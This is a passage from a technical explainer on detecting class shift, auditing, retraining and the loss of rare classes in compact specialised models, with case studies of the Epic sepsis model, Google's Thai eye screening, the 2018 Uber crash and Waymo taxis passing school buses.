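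Both error rates must be the compact model's own. If the operator used the original model's recall of 90%, the estimate would be only 3.3%. The false-alarm rate matters even more when the class is rare. If it rises unnoticed from 1% to 1.5% while the true share stays at 1%, the estimated share rises to 1.8%, nearly double the true share.

Once the operator knows the class's new share, they can use the score correction described earlier to account for it. If the share rises from 1% to 5%, the correction adds about 1.65 to the class's score.

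### Why a model can't see a class it has lost

The formula fails when recall is close to the false-alarm rate, because it then divides by a number close to zero. Suppose compression had reduced the model's recall to 2%. If the class's share of inputs then rose from 1% to 5%, the flag rate would rise from 1.01% to 1.05%. That is four extra flags in 10,000 inputs, but chance alone can easily move the count by 20 in either direction.

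An operator can detect a change only with enough inputs to make the margin of error smaller than the change. The 95% margin shrinks to the size of this change after about 260 inputs if the model's recall is 60%, and after about 250,000 if it is 2%. If recall equals the false-alarm rate, no number of inputs is enough, because the model flags members of the class at the same rate as other inputs.

If a model can no longer recognise a class after compression, it also can't detect that the class is becoming more common. The operator most needs a warning then, because the model will probably miss each new case.

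The formula can also fail if the class starts to look different as it becomes more common. If its share rises from 1% to 5% but recall falls from 60% to 13%, the flag rate stays at about 1.6%, and the operator would conclude that nothing had happened.

### Estimating many classes at once

With many classes, the operator needs a confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each label to inputs of each true class. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses this table to estimate each class's share of a set of unlabelled inputs. The paper notes that epidemiologists had used a similar method for screening tests since the 1960s.

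Suppose a wildlife model produces these labels on test images:

| Label given | True coyotes | True wolves | True foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coyote | 95% | 38% | 4% |
| Wolf | 3% | 60% | 1% |
| Fox | 2% | 2% | 95% |

Each row gives an equation. If the model labels 8.3% of new images "wolf", then:

8.3% = 0.03 × share of coyotes + 0.60 × share of wolves + 0.01 × share of foxes

If it also labels 71.1% "coyote" and 20.6% "fox", the three equations have one solution, which is 70% coyotes, 10% wolves and 20% foxes.

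Lipton and colleagues also use the model's labels to test for a shift. They compare the labels it gives to new inputs with those it gives to held-out inputs from before release, and check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. In experiments with handwritten digits, the test detected shifts more reliably when the classifier was better trained. A compact model that confuses more classes than the original will therefore tend to detect shifts less reliably.

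The method makes three assumptions:

- Each class looks the same as it did in the test data.
- Every class in the new inputs also occurred in the test data.
- The model's labels distinguish the classes well enough for the equations to have one solution.

A change in appearance breaks the first assumption and a new class breaks the second. The third fails if the model labels wolves exactly as it labels coyotes, because the equations then give only the total share of the two. This can easily happen with a rare class that the model never predicts.

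Lipton and colleagues suggest using the model's probabilities instead of its predicted labels. A model that never predicts "wolf" may still assign an average wolf probability of 20% to wolves and only 5% to coyotes, and that difference is enough for an estimate. They also suggest merging the classes that the model can't separate. This makes the remaining estimates reliable, but it doesn't help if the class that matters is one of those merged.

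They also describe a check on the first assumption. The operator reweights the old labelled inputs to match the estimated new class shares, then compares their features with those of the new inputs. A large remaining difference means something other than the class mix has changed. A negative estimated share is another reason for doubt, although for rare classes it can happen by chance.

The main alternative, expectation-maximisation (EM), works from probabilities throughout. It starts with the old class shares, adjusts the model's probabilities for each new input to match the current shares, averages the results to get new shares, and repeats until the shares stop changing. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) reports a method that consistently beat EM on two standard image collections, under several levels of shift. The method makes the same assumption, that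 each class looks the same as before, so it can't replace checking some inputs directly.

### Auditing a sample of inputs

In an audit, a person or a larger model labels a sample of the inputs that the compact model has handled. The sample has to include inputs that nobody considered suspicious, because most inputs from a class the model no longer recognises will be among them. The Windowed ε-Greedy algorithm does this kind of audit when it rechecks 1% of inputs.

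Suppose an operator wants a 95% chance of noticing that a class has risen from 1% to 5% of inputs, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The operator needs to check 181 randomly chosen inputs and raise an alarm if five or more belong to the class. If the share has risen to 5%, the sample will contain about nine on average. If the share is still 1%, the chance of five or more is about 4%, so an operator who repeats the check every week can expect around two false alarms a year.

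Smaller increases and rarer classes need far more audits:

| Rise in the class's share | Audits needed |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 5% | 181 |
| From 1% to 2% | about 1,600 |
| From 0.05% to 0.25% | about 3,700 |

The time this takes depends on how quickly inputs arrive. A clinic with 50 scans a day could complete 181 audits in four days by auditing every scan, but would need a year if it audited 1% of them.

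Auditing with a larger model is cheaper, but many of the rare cases it flags may be false alarms, as with the detector for sensitive messages. A person should check the flagged cases and a random sample of the rest.

Operators who want to estimate the total harm from mistakes should audit high-cost inputs more often. For a fixed number of audits, a standard result from survey statistics gives the most precise estimate. The number for each group should be proportional to:

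number of inputs × cost of a mistake × √(m × (1 − m))

m is the share of the group that the model gets wrong. Suppose a chat service receives 10,000 messages, and a filter marks 500 of them as questions about drug doses. A mistake on one of these does 100 times as much harm as a mistake on any other message, and the model gets 2% of each group wrong. If the service can audit 500 messages, it should audit about 420 of the dose questions and 80 of the others.

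The filter will miss some dose questions, and the service now audits fewer than one in a hundred of the other 9,500 messages. It therefore needs more random audits of those messages than the formula suggests. Operators also have to weight the results when they combine the groups, as with importance sampling.

### Retraining a compact model while it runs

Some systems retrain the small model continuously instead of waiting for an alarm. Most research on this concerns video from street cameras and cars, where light, weather and traffic change within minutes. These systems often run on computers near the cameras, because sending video to a data centre is slow and raises privacy concerns.

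*Ekya* (Bhardwaj, Xia and colleagues, 2022) divides each video into 200-second windows. A large, slow model, rather than a person, labels a small fraction of the frames in each window, and the compact model retrains on those labels.

Retraining competes with the live video for the same graphics processors (GPUs). While a model retrains, the system may have to skip frames, which lowers accuracy for the moment. Ekya therefore decides which models to retrain, and how thoroughly, in three steps:

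1. Train each model briefly on a tenth of the new data, with several settings, and predict how accurate it would become with full training. The median error of these predictions was 5.8%.
2. Move small amounts of GPU time from one job to another, and keep each change if it raises the predicted average accuracy over the window.
3. Retrain only the models for which the expected gain exceeds the loss from skipped frames.

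Ekya was up to 29% more accurate than a scheduler that divided GPU time in fixed shares, and that scheduler needed four times as many GPUs to match Ekya's accuracy. Both systems retrained their models, so these figures measure the benefit of better scheduling. In a separate comparison on dashcam video from one city, continuously retraining a compact network raised its accuracy by up to 22% over training it once.

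A larger network trained only once nearly matched the continuously retrained one, but it was 13 times slower. Much of the need for retraining therefore comes from using a small model, which can't learn all the conditions it will be used in. Reusing an old model from a period with a similar class mix was less accurate than retraining (72% compared with 78%), because the objects themselves looked different.

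Bhardwaj and colleagues measured accuracy against the larger model's labels. They found these labels very similar to human labels on a subset, but the larger model could still make errors on a rare class. If it labels some trucks as cars, the compact model learns to do the same, and its wrong answers count as correct in the test.

Retraining is much harder on drones and dashboard cameras, which have weak processors. *Legilimens* (Ramanujam, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that Ekya's median accuracy was 60% lower on a Jetson Nano, a small computer, than on a server. Retraining took 84% of the Nano's processor time, leaving little for the live video.

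Their own system stores two copies of the compact model. A base model gradually learns what different scenes have in common, and a specialised model starts from that base for each new scene. Because less has to change, retraining takes 2.8 to 10 times fewer resources than in earlier systems, and median accuracy was 18% to 45% higher. But the method depends heavily on a few training examples, and accuracy varied by up to 38% when the researchers chose these at random 100 times. *ECCO* (2025) reduces the resources needed in another way, by using similarities between cameras.

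### How retraining erases rare classes

Retraining on recent inputs can make a model forget a class that hasn't appeared lately. For each training example, the standard loss pushes the score of every class in this direction:

push on a class's score = (1 if it is the correct class, otherwise 0) − the probability the model gave it

If no example belongs to a class, the first term is always 0 and the push is always downwards. The model learns that the class doesn't occur, and training may also reuse the weights that recognised it.

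In the dashboard video that Bhardwaj and colleagues used, bicycles were fairly common in the first five windows but rarely appeared in the next two. A model that retrained only on those two windows could have become worse at recognising bicycles just before they returned. Such gaps are normal for very rare classes. If a class makes up one in 1,000 objects and each window provides 500 labelled objects, 61% of windows contain no example of it.

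Forgetting also distorts the estimate of the class's share. As recall falls, the model flags fewer inputs, so the class seems to be disappearing. Operators who use the share formula therefore have to remeasure recall and the false-alarm rate after each retraining.

The usual remedy is replay. The system stores labelled examples of every class and mixes some into each round of retraining, so that training sometimes raises the model's score for each class. Ekya uses a modified version of iCaRL, which keeps a small set of examples for each class and also trains the new model to reproduce the old one's outputs.

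Replay protects only the classes and conditions that appear in the stored examples. If all the stored bicycles are from sunny days, the model may still forget what bicycles look like in the rain, and if there are only a few examples, it may memorise those pictures. Developers should add varied examples of high-cost classes before release, since the live video may never supply enough. Storing images of people can also create a privacy problem.

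Each new version needs a quick test on the high-cost classes before it replaces the old one, and its results should be compared with those of the version that passed the original release test. With 200-second windows, a model could change 432 times a day. A loss of half a point each time would be hard to see but would add up to 10 points after 20 rounds.

### Using a better model without retraining

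Newer compact models may make much of this retraining unnecessary. *DIALER* (Ryu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested DINOv3-S, a network with 21 million weights that learned from a much larger model and about 1.7 billion images. The network was left unchanged while it sorted objects in four driving-video datasets into six classes. Its average accuracy was 88.8%, up to 16% higher than that of Ekya and three other retraining systems, and it used 47% to 89% less GPU time.

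The comparison shows that choosing a better compact model can help more than continuously updating a poor one. It doesn't show that retraining is useless, because the retraining systems used an older, weaker network.

The high average again hid poor results on rare classes:

| Class | Accuracy of the unchanged model |
|---|---|
| Car | 98.4% |
| Person | 95.5% |
| Bus | 73.1% |
| Motorcycle | 67.2% |
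| Bicycle | 66.8% |
| Truck | 53.8% |

The model labelled 41% of trucks as cars but only 0.5% of cars as trucks. On a road where 10% of vehicles are trucks and the rest are cars, it would label about 6% of vehicles as trucks.

Ryu and colleagues argue that retraining on live video works poorly because rare objects appear too rarely to learn from. Before release, their system, DIALER, learns from labelled public data to correct common confusions, such as trucks labelled as cars. In use, it rechecks low-confidence "car" and "person" labels when the GPU has spare capacity. Accuracy rose to about 72.5% on trucks, and from 61% to 75% on the four rare classes combined. Almost all of the gain came from a small correction that takes little compute and reuses features the main model has already calculated.

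Accuracy on cars fell by 0.8 points. Counting only cars and trucks, the correction adds more errors than it removes when cars outnumber trucks by more than about 23 to 1, though it may still be worthwhile if mistaking a truck for a car is more dangerous than the reverse. DIALER also does not correct confident mistakes or confusions that the developers didn't find in advance. Ryu and colleagues say that retraining still has a role when new classes appear or the inputs change so much that the prepared corrections no longer work.

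## Failures of specialised models in use

Four well-documented failures involve a hospital warning system for sepsis, an eye-disease screener in Thailand, an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, and Waymo driverless taxis that drove past stopped school buses. All four systems were specialised, and at least one was small. The published evidence points to unfamiliar inputs, design gaps, a faulty update, and mistakes by the people working with the systems. It doesn't link any of the failures to a model's size.

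### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. Missing a case is therefore a serious mistake. Epic, which makes hospital records software, built a model that uses data already in a patient's record to warn staff about sepsis.

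The first version was small as well as specialised. It was a regression, a formula that multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Epic designed it to be small, so there is no larger original to compare it with.

The Epic sepsis model's performance varied greatly between evaluations. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found a recall of 33% and a precision of 12%. At those rates, for every 100 patients with sepsis, the model catches 33 and raises about 242 false alarms.

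These evaluations measured the loss but did not isolate its cause. Hospitals differ in their patients and record-keeping, and researchers define sepsis differently.

The false alarm rate also depends on whether evaluators count predictions or patients, because the model scores each patient repeatedly. Suppose it scores a patient every hour for four days, with a 0.5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the scores were independent, a patient without sepsis would have a 38% chance of at least one false alarm. Real scores an hour apart tend to be similar, so the figure would be lower but still far above 0.5%.

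Many evaluators use only each patient's highest score. Unless they exclude late scores, they can credit the model with a warning that came after doctors had already started treatment.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It combines many decision trees and is trained on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These are higher than most results for the first version, but the two versions were tested on different patients, so the gain from local training is uncertain.

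The second version still had low precision, raised many alerts and performed very differently across institutions. Low precision is hard to avoid when a condition is rare, as with the detector for sensitive chat messages.

The same study notes that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them on their own patients. Before relying on the model, a hospital could measure its recall and precision by running it on past records, or on current patients without showing staff the alerts.

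### Google's eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, but early treatment can prevent much of the harm. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 200 retinal specialists. In its screening programme, nurses photographed patients' eyes, made a first assessment and sent the pictures to an ophthalmologist. Google built a specialised model that could assess the photographs immediately.

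The model had done well in an earlier test on Thai patients, but that test used only photographs clear enough to assess. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) analysed 25,326 "gradable" images, so it did not measure how many photographs from an ordinary clinic the model would be unable to use.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system. They found that conditions there affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. The system rejected photographs that were too poor to assess, and those patients then needed another photograph or a referral.

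Rejecting a poor photograph is safer than guessing, but it can still lead to missed disease. Suppose the model catches 95% of cases in clear photographs but rejects the photographs of 20 of every 100 patients with the disease. It catches 76 of the other 80. If 10 of the 20 rejected patients go to a hospital and doctors diagnose all 10, the programme finds 86 of the 100 cases. Recall measured only on clear photographs would still be 95%.

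*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a larger study in the national screening programme, measured the model's accuracy on patients as they arrived. The model was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. Staff referred 2,412 of the 7,651 patients, or 31.5%, because of eye disease, poor vision or an unusable photograph. Retinal specialists checked every image as a safety measure, so the study doesn't show how safe the model would be without them.

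Google's own researchers, working with Thailand's health ministry, identified the problems in the clinics through observation and interviews. These methods are good for finding out why a procedure breaks down, but they can't measure how much vision loss resulted. The evidence points to poor photographs and the surrounding procedure, but it doesn't show whether a larger model could have read more of the rejected photographs.

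### The Uber test car in Arizona

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. An experimental system was driving the car, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's recorded data to reconstruct the crash and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

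The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", then predicted its path. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never labelled her a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between the two paths above |
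| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Every time the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Someone walking steadily across the road could therefore look like a series of new objects, none of which had moved. The software also assumed that bicycles and vehicles would travel along their lane. To predict that a pedestrian would cross the road where there was no crossing, it had to keep labelling that person a pedestrian long enough to measure their movement.

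The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 76 feet away. To stop in that distance, the car would have had to brake at about 0.8 g, or 0.8 times the acceleration due to gravity, even if the brakes had worked instantly. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, but Uber had limited the software to 0.71 g.

Uber had also programmed the software to wait one second before reacting to such an emergency, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The operator got no warning during that second. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, and the car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit the woman.

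The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Records show that a television programme was streaming to her phone throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards it. Investigators calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. They also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including its weak risk assessment and supervision of operators.

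Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely met people crossing the road away from pedestrian crossings. The company used motorised dummies on a test track to train operators for this situation. The software's designers could have used the same exercise to test whether the system recognised such pedestrians, including one pushing a bicycle.

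Uber had disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking, partly because the Volvo radar could interfere with Uber's. In Volvo's simulations, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. An outside laboratory, Thatcham Research, later recreated the crash with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed down considerably.

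After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed, allowed for people crossing the road anywhere, and braked without the one-second delay. Uber also turned Volvo's emergency braking back on, put a second person in each car and limited tests to 25 mph. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time.

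Uber's system was specialised for driving on roads that the company had mapped. The software's designers had left out a familiar situation, and the company then relied on a single person to make up for the omission. People had been crossing that way all along, so the inputs had not changed. The NTSB's account of the cause doesn't mention the size of the system's models.

### Waymo's taxis and school buses

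US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its flashing red lights and extended stop arm signal that children are getting on or off. In autumn 2025, some of the driverless taxis that Waymo runs in several US cities stopped or slowed for school buses, then drove past while the signals were still active.

The best-known early case involved a Waymo self-driving taxi in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. NHTSA, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, reports in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that the taxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its far side, passing near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month.

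Waymo explained the cause in a recall notice filed in December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included a feature to stop taxis from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a taxi waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and made it drive on.

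Waymo's recall covered 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. Its vehicles were driving about two million miles a week, so this was about one citation per 1.2 million miles. These incidents would barely have changed an average safety score per mile, although each one put children at risk. The count also excludes any violation that nobody recorded.

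School buses are much more common once the school year starts, so violations would have risen in early autumn even if the software had stayed the same. A better measure than the number of violations is the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which the taxi drives on too early. Waymo said in January 2026 that its cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week, but that figure is national, while the best counts of violations come from individual school districts.

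Waymo's explanation may not cover every incident. The company says the behaviour appeared only with the August release, which reached most vehicles in mid-September. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of those happened before the release, they must have had another cause.

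Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, but CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four more violations in Austin by late January. The NTSB began its own investigation.

One of these incidents had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a taxi in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

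In this incident, the taxi escalated a high-cost input to a remote worker, who gave the wrong answer. Even a low error rate among remote workers can lead to regular violations. Suppose a fleet meets 2,000 stopped school buses a week, asks for help with 10% of them, and gets a wrong answer to 1% of those requests. The fleet would pass two buses illegally each week, even if its software made no mistakes.

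In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. The regulator said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete, The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

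Incidents continued after the fix, but it may still have made them less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, and the period after the fix was much longer. If there were 20 incidents in the 9 weeks before the fix and 30 in the 45 weeks after it, most would have happened afterwards, but the weekly rate would have fallen by 70%. Changes in fleet size and the school calendar would also affect the comparison.

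Waymo's system is specialised for driving within particular areas, but the recall notice doesn't mention the size of the system's models. The company says a software update caused the first group of incidents. Investigators have not yet explained the later ones.

### Which checks would have revealed the problems

| Case | Main cause | Warning sign | Check that could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
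| Sepsis model | Not established, but results varied between hospitals | Hospitals adopted it without a local test | Recall and precision on the hospital's own patients |
| Eye screening | Poor photographs and the clinics' procedures | The earlier test used only clear photographs | A trial in ordinary clinics that counts rejected photographs |
| Uber | A distracted operator, and software that did not allow for people crossing anywhere | Operators often met such pedestrians | Staged crossings on a test track |
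| Waymo | An update, according to Waymo, and causes still under investigation | A change in how the software predicted other road users' behaviour | Old and new software run on the same school bus encounters |

Developers can't test every situation a system might meet, so these checks are easier to identify after a failure. But Uber already knew that pedestrians cross roads away from crossings, and vehicles are legally required to stop for school buses, so both situations belonged on a list of high-cost inputs from the start. Hospitals and clinics could also have found their problems with an ordinary trial, without guessing the cause in advance.

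Waymo's case shows why developers should run a paired comparison of the old and new releases before an update, even when they haven't compressed the model. They can replay recorded encounters with stopped school buses through both and examine every case where only the new release drives on. A simulated bus may not react realistically to the taxi, but this matters less when the bus is standing still. The recordings should include different cities, kinds of bus and light conditions. According to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026), Waymo met Austin's school district in December 2025 to review data on light patterns, but it had already replaced the faulty release by then.

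A paired test of the software alone would not have caught the remote worker's mistake in January or the Uber operator's distraction. To catch these, a company has to test people under realistic conditions, including long periods in which nothing happens. Uber's inward-facing cameras had already recorded the operator's behaviour. Managers were supposed to check such videos at random, but Uber couldn't document how often they did.

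The sepsis model and the eye screener show how much a trial's result depends on which inputs it includes. A large, carefully run test can still miss the main problem if it leaves out unreadable photographs or uses another hospital's patients. Adding more of the same images would make the result more precise but no more relevant to the clinic.

### Could compression have contributed?

None of these four cases includes a test of a compressed model and its original on the same inputs, so none is evidence that compression caused a failure in use. The closest comparison is Volvo's simulation of the Uber crash, but Volvo's braking system and Uber's driving software were separate products.

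Laboratory studies show that compression can worsen performance on rare classes, but these cases can't show how often or by how much it does so in practice. The loss could be larger in use than in the laboratory, for example if a camera produces the kind of noise that heavily pruned networks handle badly. It could also be small compared with other problems, such as the differences between hospitals in the sepsis evaluations.

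An operator can separate the two effects by saving inputs from actual use and later running the original model on them. Suppose recall on a high-cost class looks like this:

| | Laboratory test | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 65% |
| Compact model | 85% | 60% |

The new inputs lowered recall by 25 points in both models, while compression lowered it by 5 points both in the laboratory and in use. Going back to the original model would recover only 5 of the 30 points lost, so the operator should look first at the inputs. If the compact model's recall in use had been 40%, compression would have accounted for 25 points of the loss there, far more than the 5 points measured in the laboratory.

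The saved inputs must be a random sample of the class, not just the compact model's mistakes. On inputs that the compact model got wrong, the original can only do as well or better, so it will look better even if the two are equally accurate overall. A random sample also includes the inputs that only the compact model gets right. Operators may need months to collect enough examples of a rare class, and they need permission to store medical records or images of people.
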